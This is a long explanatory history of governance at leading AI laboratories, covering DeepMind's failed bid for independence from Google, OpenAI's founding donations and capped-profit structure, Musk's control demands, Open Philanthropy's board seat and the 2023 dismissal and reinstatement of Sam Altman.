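From about 2015 the founders tried to obtain a legal structure that would keep DeepMind partly outside Google's control. Most of what is known about the talks comes from Parmy Olson's reporting in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarizes the options that DeepMind's leaders proposed, including a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. The leaders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build.

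Google answered that independence made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind. In 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million. It billed £54 million to other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, which covered only a fraction of its costs. If DeepMind had become a true nonprofit, it could not have paid Google a return on this money, and either Google would have had to keep funding a laboratory it no longer controlled or DeepMind would have had to look for money elsewhere.

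The founders had some leverage. Many of the researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Hodson thought that Google would rather have them work for it indirectly than lose them to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's successes, such as beating a champion at the board game Go in 2016, were also excellent publicity. Larry Page, the Google co-founder who ran Alphabet, was sympathetic to Hassabis, but Sundar Pichai replaced him as chief executive in December 2019. Resigning would also have been expensive for the founders, who were due large payments from the sale if they stayed. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed those payments back by two years.

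Google ended the talks in April 2021, and the founders did not get the structure they had asked for to limit Google's power over them. Singh adds that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work from then on. It is unclear whether this board replaced the one from 2014 or existed alongside it.

Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. The merger gave him control over far more people and computing power. It also made the 2014 terms harder to apply, because the new unit's Gemini models were the work of both laboratories and went straight into Google's products.

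### The weapons pledge

In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a defence contract, Google published AI Principles that included a commitment not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Unlike the promise reportedly made to DeepMind's founders, this commitment was public and covered the whole company. But Google could change the policy whenever it liked, and it removed the commitment in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the accompanying blog post, which argued that democracies should lead the development of AI.

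In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, as Nolan reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). OpenAI, Microsoft and others signed similar agreements. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June after months of trying to change the company's position from inside.

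A group of DeepMind's London staff began a campaign for union recognition in May, the first formal attempt at a leading AI laboratory. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service. A recognized union could make Google negotiate over pay and working conditions, but it probably could not make it give up a defence contract.

### Who decides on safety now

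Google's employees and directors have the final say, according to the company's documents. Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) names the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind as the body that approves new model releases. An AGI Futures Council, made up of members of Google's senior management and Alphabet's board, considers the longer-term risks and benefits of AGI. The council makes recommendations but has no stated power to stop a release.

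Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets out the rules for the most serious risks. It defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could, without precautions, contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Google tests a new model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company. If the model has reached one, staff must add protections and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

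Google decides what is acceptable, and when it weighs the risk of misuse, it may consider what other companies have already released. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few protections, Google's model adds little danger. That reasoning is sound for any single release, but if every company used it, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. Google can also revise the framework and expects to do so substantially. A commentary on the new version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it an improvement overall but describes the governance section as thin and outside accountability as limited.

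Google defends the arrangement by saying that safety work is now part of developing each product, with checks from the first research to monitoring after release. Before releasing Gemini 3, it also gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from independent testers such as Apollo Research. Google DeepMind adds in the framework that some precautions do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them. These are fair points. A separate ethics board that met a few times a year could hardly have tested every model, and the 2014 board published nothing that would let outsiders compare the two systems. But the outside testers advise Google and cannot overrule it. Lévesque classes Alphabet as a traditional for-profit corporation, so its directors lack even the balancing duty that a PBC's directors have.

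On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stopped running the laboratory. According to the news agency ANI's *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026), he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and said that AGI was "close at hand". Google did not appoint another chief executive for the unit. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously its chief technology officer, now runs it from California as a senior vice president and reports directly to Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and its research freedom.

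## OpenAI's founding gifts and its capped-profit company, 2015 to 2019

OpenAI's founders wanted a laboratory outside Google that could compete with DeepMind. According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit, they had concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, proposed the idea to Musk in May 2015. The engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever joined them, and in December the four founded OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs.

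In a November 2015 email, which OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, Musk told Altman that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better than a nonprofit alone. The others preferred a nonprofit, and he went along with it.

### The $1 billion pledge and the money that arrived

Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk replied in an email, which OpenAI (2024) released after he first sued the company, that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless." He suggested announcing $1 billion and offered to cover whatever nobody else provided. OpenAI's founding announcement said that its donors had committed $1 billion, but that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years.

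The tax filings on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show what came in, here in millions of dollars:

| Year | Contributions | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 |
| 2020 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| Total | 133.2 | 107.8 |

Donors therefore gave about 13 percent of the announced sum in five years. In 2021 they gave $3,066.

Musk gave roughly $38 million, a little under 30 percent of the total. About a third of his money, $12.7 million, paid the rent on OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020, and most of the rest came in quarterly gifts of $5 million in 2016 and 2017. He became visibly irritated at trial when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about the missing money, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He had testified that he began to lose confidence in Altman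 and Brockman during talks in 2017, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

In November 2017 Musk made his own complaint about the pledge, telling Brockman and Sutskever that he had expected to be one of several donors but had supplied 70 percent of the cash, while people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing. Brockman's notes of the conversation appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). The complaint was roughly fair, since OpenAI received $47 million in 2016 and 2017 and Musk's quarterly gifts alone made up more than half of it.

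Other donors overtook Musk in 2018. OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million that year and raised just under $50 million. The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026) lists the main donors as Reid Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation; the video game executive Gabe Newell; Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna; Amazon's cloud computing business; Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research; and Fidelity Charitable. Fidelity Charitable sponsors donor-advised funds, so its name does not reveal who recommended the gift. One donor supplied 40 percent of the year's contributions. OpenAI's *Schedule O*, an attachment to the 2018 tax return, records a $20 million gift pledged in 2017 and paid in 2018, but does not name the donor.

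Musk gave his own money through intermediaries. OpenAI had no tax exemption until November 2016, so at its request he first gave to YC.org, a charity linked to Y Combinator, which acted as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor. YC.org assured him beforehand that it could pass the money on. Later he gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, which became the legal owners of the money. Neither side in the lawsuit could point to a case where an intermediary had failed to pay OpenAI as Musk asked. The arrangement caused no trouble while he and OpenAI were on good terms, but once they were in court, OpenAI (2025) argued that he had never made a cash donation to it.

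### What the founding documents required

OpenAI's legal purpose was broad and did not mention safety. Its certificate of incorporation, reproduced in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), describes the purpose as funding the "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology would benefit the public, and OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The certificate also ruled out private gain and dedicated OpenAI's property irrevocably to its purposes.

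In November 2015, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. The bylaws that took effect in January 2016 do not contain this rule. The board could still have stopped a dangerous release under its general powers, but staff did not have to ask it first.

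OpenAI's bylaws gave donors very little power. OpenAI kept complete control over the use of contributions unless the board resolved otherwise in a particular case. The directors were the corporation's only members, so they elected one another and could remove a colleague without giving a reason. The California registration lists three directors (Musk, Altman and Chris Clark, OpenAI's president at the time), so Musk had one vote in three. As co-chair, he was well placed to ask for a resolution restricting the use of his gifts. OpenAI disclosed no agreement with him in its 2016 application for tax exemption.

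In its application, OpenAI told the IRS that it did not intend to enter joint ventures with for-profit organizations or "to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to AP's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. An applicant has to describe its plans honestly, but it may change them later.

The early emails about openness do not clearly support either side. In June 2015 Musk agreed with Altman that they should keep discussing which work to publish. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". After that exchange, he can hardly have believed that OpenAI had promised to publish everything. But Sutskever was writing about the science, and did not mention that OpenAI might sell exclusive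 access to its models.

Of these statements, only the certificate and the bylaws clearly bound OpenAI. The attorneys general and the directors could enforce the certificate, but phrases such as "seek to" and "when applicable" left the board to decide when to publish. In April 2020 OpenAI amended the certificate to remove the words about open source, promise to seek to "distribute" the technology instead, and state its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The announcement and the emails recorded intentions, though Musk later argued in court that they had made his gifts conditional. His own promise to cover the shortfall was also made only by email. OpenAI (2025) complained in a court pleading that he had never honoured it, but does not seem to have tried to collect the money.

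### Why the founders thought they needed billions

In early 2017 OpenAI's researchers were training software to play the video game Dota 2, and found that it kept improving with more computing power. In July Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a memo on what this meant. He wrote that AI breakthroughs had usually come from training runs of seven to ten days, because researchers lose track of anything slower, so the available hardware limited what anyone could discover. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, while OpenAI had 600 and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought AGI might ultimately take up to $10 billion of hardware.

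That was about 350 times what OpenAI spent in 2017. Its immediate needs were much smaller. Sutskever put the cost of the extra chips at $12 million plus running costs, and Brockman's notes from November give $150 million as the upper limit for 2018. A nonprofit with wealthy backers could perhaps have raised that, so the case for a new legal form depended on a forecast of how fast costs would grow. The forecast was good. By OpenAI's account, GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, its 2018 predecessor.

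The founders discussed a merger with Cerebras, a start-up that made AI chips, and Brockman sketched a path from nonprofit to for-profit company to government project. They also considered a public benefit corporation, which they called a "B-corp". Musk favoured a change. According to Brockman's notes, Musk said on July 13 that the nonprofit had been right at first but might not be any longer. After OpenAI's software beat a leading Dota player in August, Musk wrote that it was time for the next step and called the victory "the triggering event".

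### Musk's terms

In September Musk asked to be chief executive of the new company and to own between 50 and 60 percent of its shares. OpenAI says that he told the others he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he surprised them when they discussed succession by talking about his children controlling AGI.

Musk set out his plan for the board in an email to Sutskever. First-round investors would appoint four directors, and Musk would hold most of that round's shares. Holders of ordinary shares would elect three more, in practice Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Later investors and independent members would bring the board to about 12, or perhaps 16 if it really ended up "deciding the fate of the world".

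Four seats out of 12 are a minority, and at 16 Musk would have had the 25 percent influence that he described as his minimum. But with only the first seven seats filled, his appointees would have outnumbered the other founders by four to three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", and that this would change quickly. Whether it changed would have been partly up to him. Under his plan, the board could add or remove a director only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block a change. Musk's four appointees could have refused every newcomer and kept their majority. (The other three founders could also have blocked newcomers, but that would not have helped them.)

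Musk had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, on September 15. Five days later Brockman and Sutskever told him that they could not accept the terms. They worried that he would keep absolute control once the company got close to AGI, whatever he intended now, and reminded him that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". They also told Altman that they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and admitted that the prospect of a financial return had made them careless about who would control the company.

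Musk answered nine minutes later. He wrote that the others could either leave and start something themselves or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". He stopped his quarterly gifts but kept paying the rent. Altman testified that OpenAI was left with "an extremely short runway of cash". Hoffman then paid for salaries and operations until OpenAI could raise more money.

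Musk had used his strongest form of pressure, and it failed because another donor stepped in. In early October he offered new terms through Shivon Zilis, his liaison with OpenAI. According to OpenAI, he wanted two more board seats and a commitment that Brockman and Sutskever would stay for some time and would not recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. They never accepted the terms.

### The two versions of the break

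Musk says that his co-founders deceived him. He had told them either to leave or to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The next day, Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about "the non-profit structure", and Brockman told Zilis that he would like to continue with it. But Brockman wrote privately in November that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", and that if they said they were committed to the nonprofit and changed its form three months later, "it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be nice to be making billions, and that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

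OpenAI replies that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself and lost interest only when he could not control it. Its fuller extracts from Brockman's notes support part of this. Musk's lawyers had quoted Musk as wanting OpenAI to remain a "philanthropic endeavor", but in the notes he asks how to move from a nonprofit to something "essentially" philanthropic that would be a B-corp or an ordinary company, while keeping the nonprofit in some form. OpenAI also argues that the line about a lie explains why Brockman and Sutskever refused to give Musk the commitment he wanted. In the same notes, Sutskever says he could be happy with a nonprofit.

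Judging by the documents, Musk almost certainly accepted a for-profit company in principle, and Brockman probably wasn't being open with him in November. Brockman expected Musk to say, correctly, that "we weren't honest with him in the end". Neither side's conduct that autumn suggests that anyone considered the nonprofit form essential, and they disagreed mainly about who would run whatever organization came next.

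Over the winter Musk proposed that Tesla absorb OpenAI and fund it, and the others refused. They considered raising $10 billion by selling a new cryptocurrency. By OpenAI's account, Musk first agreed to the idea and then turned against it, as did the others. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit", arguing that its biggest tool was the moral high ground. Musk resigned from the board in February, saying he would work on AI at Tesla. In December he told his former colleagues that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

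### The Charter

Altman emailed Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter on April 2, 2018, and OpenAI published it that month. The Charter is a short statement of principles, separate from the certificate of incorporation. In it, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power", and declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (quoted in *OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Questioned in Musk Lawsuit*).

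OpenAI's most unusual promise was to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously, and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that in the last stage before AGI, competing developers would have no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Hassabis had similarly hoped to gather the best developers into one team.

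The Charter's commitment to help a competitor is difficult to apply, because OpenAI decides whether the competitor shares its values, is careful enough and is close to succeeding. A laboratory's leaders will rarely think that about their fiercest rival. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society, which gives its leaders a reason to keep competing. The duty to humanity has no obvious enforcer either, since a donor or a member of the public could not sue under the Charter to make OpenAI help Google.

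OpenAI still cited the Charter in its 2025 pleading as a statement of its mission. By December 2026 it had not announced that any competitor met the condition, although Hassabis had called AGI "close at hand" in August. OpenAI's leaders decide whether to keep the promise, though it can still embarrass the company and staff can appeal to it.

### How the capped-profit company worked

On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners put in money and have little say. The nonprofit controlled the general partner, and investors and employees held limited interests in the profits. Investors in OpenAI LP therefore did not get the votes on the nonprofit's board that Musk had demanded in 2017.

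Under the partnership's terms, the general partner's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The board could therefore use the Charter as a legal defence if an investor complained that it had passed up a profitable product for the sake of safety, but the terms did not let anyone force the board to pass one up. Altman assured Musk that the investors understood "they should never expect a profit". A draft message to Musk from 2022, which OpenAI later published, says that the board could also cancel all the equity if safety required it.

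OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes in the partnership at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. The voting rule was sensible, but it took effect only if the board itself recognized a conflict. It also did not cover other loyalties, such as friendship with the chief executive.

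The last element was a cap on investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times the money they put in, and OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

Suppose that one investor puts in $10 million and that nobody else has a claim on the profits. The ceiling is 100 × $10 million, or $1 billion. The company's payments are then divided as follows:

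| Total paid out | Investor's share | Nonprofit's share |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $1 billion and one dollar | $1 billion | One dollar |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

Investors receive all profits up to the cap, and the nonprofit receives the rest. The nonprofit may therefore get nothing if the company is merely a good business, but it gets nearly everything if the company becomes one of the most profitable in history.

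Few investments return 100 times the money invested. Early investors in DeepMind made about 50 times their money when Google bought it, so a cap of 100 times would not have reduced their return. In OpenAI LP, many investors and employees held capped interests, each with its own cap. OpenAI's representative testified that the caps totaled "north of $250 billion", which the partnership had to pay out before the nonprofit received any of the excess. Musk calls the cap illusory for this reason. The cap was designed for the possibility that AGI would earn trillions, and it did very little otherwise. The founders could answer that $250 billion would be a modest price for the capital in that case.

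The nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the for-profit business in return for control and a distant claim on its profits. The nonprofit's own spending fell by more than 90 percent in a year (Fortune, 2026). The donors who had paid for the research received no shares for their gifts, though some could make new investments. Hoffman, whose money had kept OpenAI going in 2017, invested through his charitable foundation. He led the first round with the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and joined the nonprofit's board. OpenAI offered Musk a stake, but he declined and asked Altman to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

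### Microsoft's first billion

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI LP, more than seven times what all the donors gave from 2016 to 2020. Its share of the profits was capped at $20 billion, 20 times its investment. Microsoft would also build a supercomputer for OpenAI and become its only supplier of cloud computing.

In March 2018, when Altman described his plans for a commercial venture, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had paid for an open project so that its staff could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back".

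The 2019 agreement gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not open source it. Under its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI was still supposed to seek to open source its technology "when applicable". Microsoft could enforce the specific terms of its contract, but the donors had only a general aim that the board could interpret. Microsoft had no seat on the board that controlled the partnership, but OpenAI now depended on it for computing power, and only another very large company could have replaced it.

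Returns on later investments were capped at lower multiples, as OpenAI had said they would be. Microsoft could receive up to six times its money, or $12 billion on the $2 billion it invested in 2021 and $60 billion on the $10 billion it agreed in January 2023 to invest. But the 2023 agreement let the $60 billion limit grow by 20 percent a year from January 2025. Ten such increases would have raised it to about $370 billion, or 37 times the investment. Unless profits grew very quickly, the rising limit would have kept delaying the point at which the nonprofit began to be paid on that investment. OpenAI dropped the caps when it restructured in 2025, before the nonprofit reached that point.

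## Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board, 2017 to 2023

In 2017, Open Philanthropy obtained a seat on the board that controlled OpenAI with a grant of $30 million. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion two years later without getting a seat. Holden Karnofsky served on the board until 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined that September. In November 2023, she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he was reinstated within four days.

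### The terms of the grant

According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years in general support. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no equity, and the published terms include no right to take the money back or to name Karnofsky's successor.

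OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed the broader arrangement because it wanted a close relationship with a laboratory that was trying to build "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted that description. It expected the money alone to do some good, but it made the grant mainly for the chance to influence how OpenAI approached safety and governance. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organizations that only worked on the risks.

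Open Philanthropy also expected some disagreements with OpenAI. OpenAI had at first argued that AI should be spread as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy suspected that laboratories might have to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 OpenAI had moved towards that view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear dispute between them.

The $30 million grant was 60 times the size of the one Open Philanthropy had made to MIRI the year before. Open Philanthropy was usually reluctant to supply too much of an organization's budget, because the organization might then answer mainly to its funder, and the funder might be blamed for the organization's actions. Open Philanthropy was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget because OpenAI had other large sources of money. But OpenAI's donors gave far less than they had announced, and the grant made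 up about a quarter of all they gave from 2017 to 2019.

Open Philanthropy may also have paid its grant faster than planned. An unnamed donor pledged $20 million to OpenAI in 2017 and paid it in 2018. That amount matches what remained of the grant after the first payment, and Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, was among OpenAI's main donors that year. If the $20 million was the rest of the grant, Open Philanthropy had nothing left to withhold when OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019.

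The grant page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy said its view of OpenAI as one of the two leading laboratories rested largely on its technical advisers' opinions, so it was relying in part on people who worked at OpenAI. It had also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organizations.

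### Karnofsky on the board

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. As long as there was promising work to do, he expected to argue for more research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He also wanted OpenAI to analyse future policy problems thoroughly and to concentrate on high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy hoped he would also improve OpenAI's connections with groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute.

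Much less is known about what Karnofsky achieved. Directors normally keep board discussions private, and the accounts from Open Philanthropy's side say only in general terms that he kept safety and governance on the agenda and pressed OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage, but he gave no example of a decision he had changed. He accepted that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also set some important precedents, and he did not accept that it had been harmful overall.

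The largest decision of his term was to create the capped-profit company. OpenAI had published its Charter the year before, also during his term. He was one of two directors responsible for safety and governance, so he presumably had a say in both the Charter and the new company, though it is unclear how much he contributed or whether he had doubts. There was a reasonable case for the company, since it could raise capital while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. But it also made the board's job harder, because the directors now had to supervise a business with investors.

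Open Philanthropy planned to review the partnership informally each year and more thoroughly after three years. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI's leaders still agreed with it on the main issues. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI was clearly helping to reduce the risks of AI, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was moving it in that direction. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any answers to these questions, although it had been more open about MIRI. In 2025 its page on the grant still contained only the reasoning from 2017. It evidently did not renew the grant on the same scale, since all of OpenAI's donors together gave only $2.7 million in 2020.

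### Toner's arrival and the shrinking board

Karnofsky stayed on for about a year after the three-year grant ended. He left in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which created a potential conflict of interest. OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment on September 8. She was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and had earlier advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI strategy at Open Philanthropy. She shared many of Karnofsky's concerns, but Open Philanthropy no longer had an obvious claim to the seat, and it is unclear whether he had recommended her.

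That autumn the board had nine members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The six outsiders were Toner; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined in 2018; Reid Hoffman; Shivon Zilis; and the politician Will Hurd, whom OpenAI had appointed in May for his knowledge of public policy (OpenAI, 2021). By November 2023 Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had left and the board had not replaced them, so it had six directors, three of whom were employees.

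These departures gave Altman's critics a chance to remove him, because Sutskever and the three outsiders now made up a majority of the six-member board. Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025. In the published *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until most of the directors were no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman.

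### The case against Altman

Toner and McCauley explained their votes in video depositions that the jury in Musk's lawsuit saw in May 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*, Toner testified that Altman had not given the board candid and complete information about the safety risks of OpenAI's products, and said she "was used to the board not being informed about things." One of her concerns was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review risky models before release. In November 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, and Altman told the directors that it did not need one.

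According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and warnings from senior staff. She had been cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's structure when she joined, because it was meant to withstand pressure from investors. But the structure worked only if managers kept the directors informed, and she had come to doubt what the chief executive told them. Zilis, who left before the dismissal, had also worried about Altman's candour. She had been uneasy about a proposal to buy power from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. However, both men had disclosed their interest and not voted on the deal.

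Relations between Toner and Altman had also deteriorated. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper on AI safety that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safeguards. Altman told her the paper concerned him because the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Sutskever remembered the paper as praising Anthropic. He considered it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI, and at one point he supported removing Toner from the board.

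Sutskever gave the outside directors most of their written evidence against Altman. The three directors, probably through D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo as a disappearing email. It opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever did not send the memo to Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

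The memo was weaker than its length suggests. Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people it named as witnesses or participants, and he did not know whether the other directors had. He admitted in 2025 that he had never known firsthand whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. He still thought secondhand information was useful as a reason to investigate further. Toner's testimony on the missing review was more definite, and she and McCauley could also draw on years of their own dealings with Altman.

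### The dismissal and the return

The directors fired Altman in a video call on November 17, 2023. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman and made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman then resigned from the company. The announcement gave no examples of Altman's lack of candor, so staff and investors had little reason to side with four directors against a successful chief executive.

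Sutskever had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way, but over the weekend many threatened to resign. McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft announced that the two men would lead a new AI department there and offered jobs to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them, according to Good Morning America. Microsoft could therefore hire the people OpenAI depended on, many of whom also held stakes in OpenAI's for-profit business.

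The board also lost the support of Murati, its choice of interim chief. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that Murati, whose screenshots had filled the memo, led the effort to bring Altman back. On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming company Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

Meanwhile, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei that weekend. He opposed the idea, but the other directors were much more receptive, especially Toner. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had approached the other first. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. OpenAI's lawyer drew attention in the deposition to Toner's past at Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky's marriage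 to Daniela Amodei, but the transcript contains no evidence that Open Philanthropy had any part in the talks or the dismissal. The merger would also have resembled the help that the Charter promised to a careful rival.

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. This is correct for a charity, whose directors may give up a valuable business to protect its purpose. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but he did not think these qualified. A practical objection was that if the researchers had moved to Microsoft, they would probably have kept building the same systems without any nonprofit overseeing them.

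Altman returned as chief executive on November 21. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, attributes the reversal to the employees' revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Neither group could vote the directors out, and the bylaws did not require them to resign. The directors who left agreed to do so because the company was about to lose its staff.

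### The outside review

In December a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 the committee published a summary of the findings, but the board did not release the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes.

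According to the summary OpenAI published, the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement accurately described their reasons. But they had acted quickly, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to reduce management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. WilmerHale also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

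The criticism of the process is convincing. Sutskever largely agreed with it, testifying that the board had rushed because it was inexperienced. The finding that Altman's conduct did not compel the board to remove him is less informative, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when it doesn't have to, and the summary includes no finding on whether Altman had misled the directors. The committee that chose to publish only a summary belonged to a board formed as part of the agreement to bring him back, though Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

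Toner said in December 2023 that the dismissal was about trust and had nothing to do with AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reports. Her later testimony focused on safety reviews, but the two accounts are compatible. The directors thought they could not rely on Altman to tell them if a product was dangerous, though they had not concluded that any particular product was.

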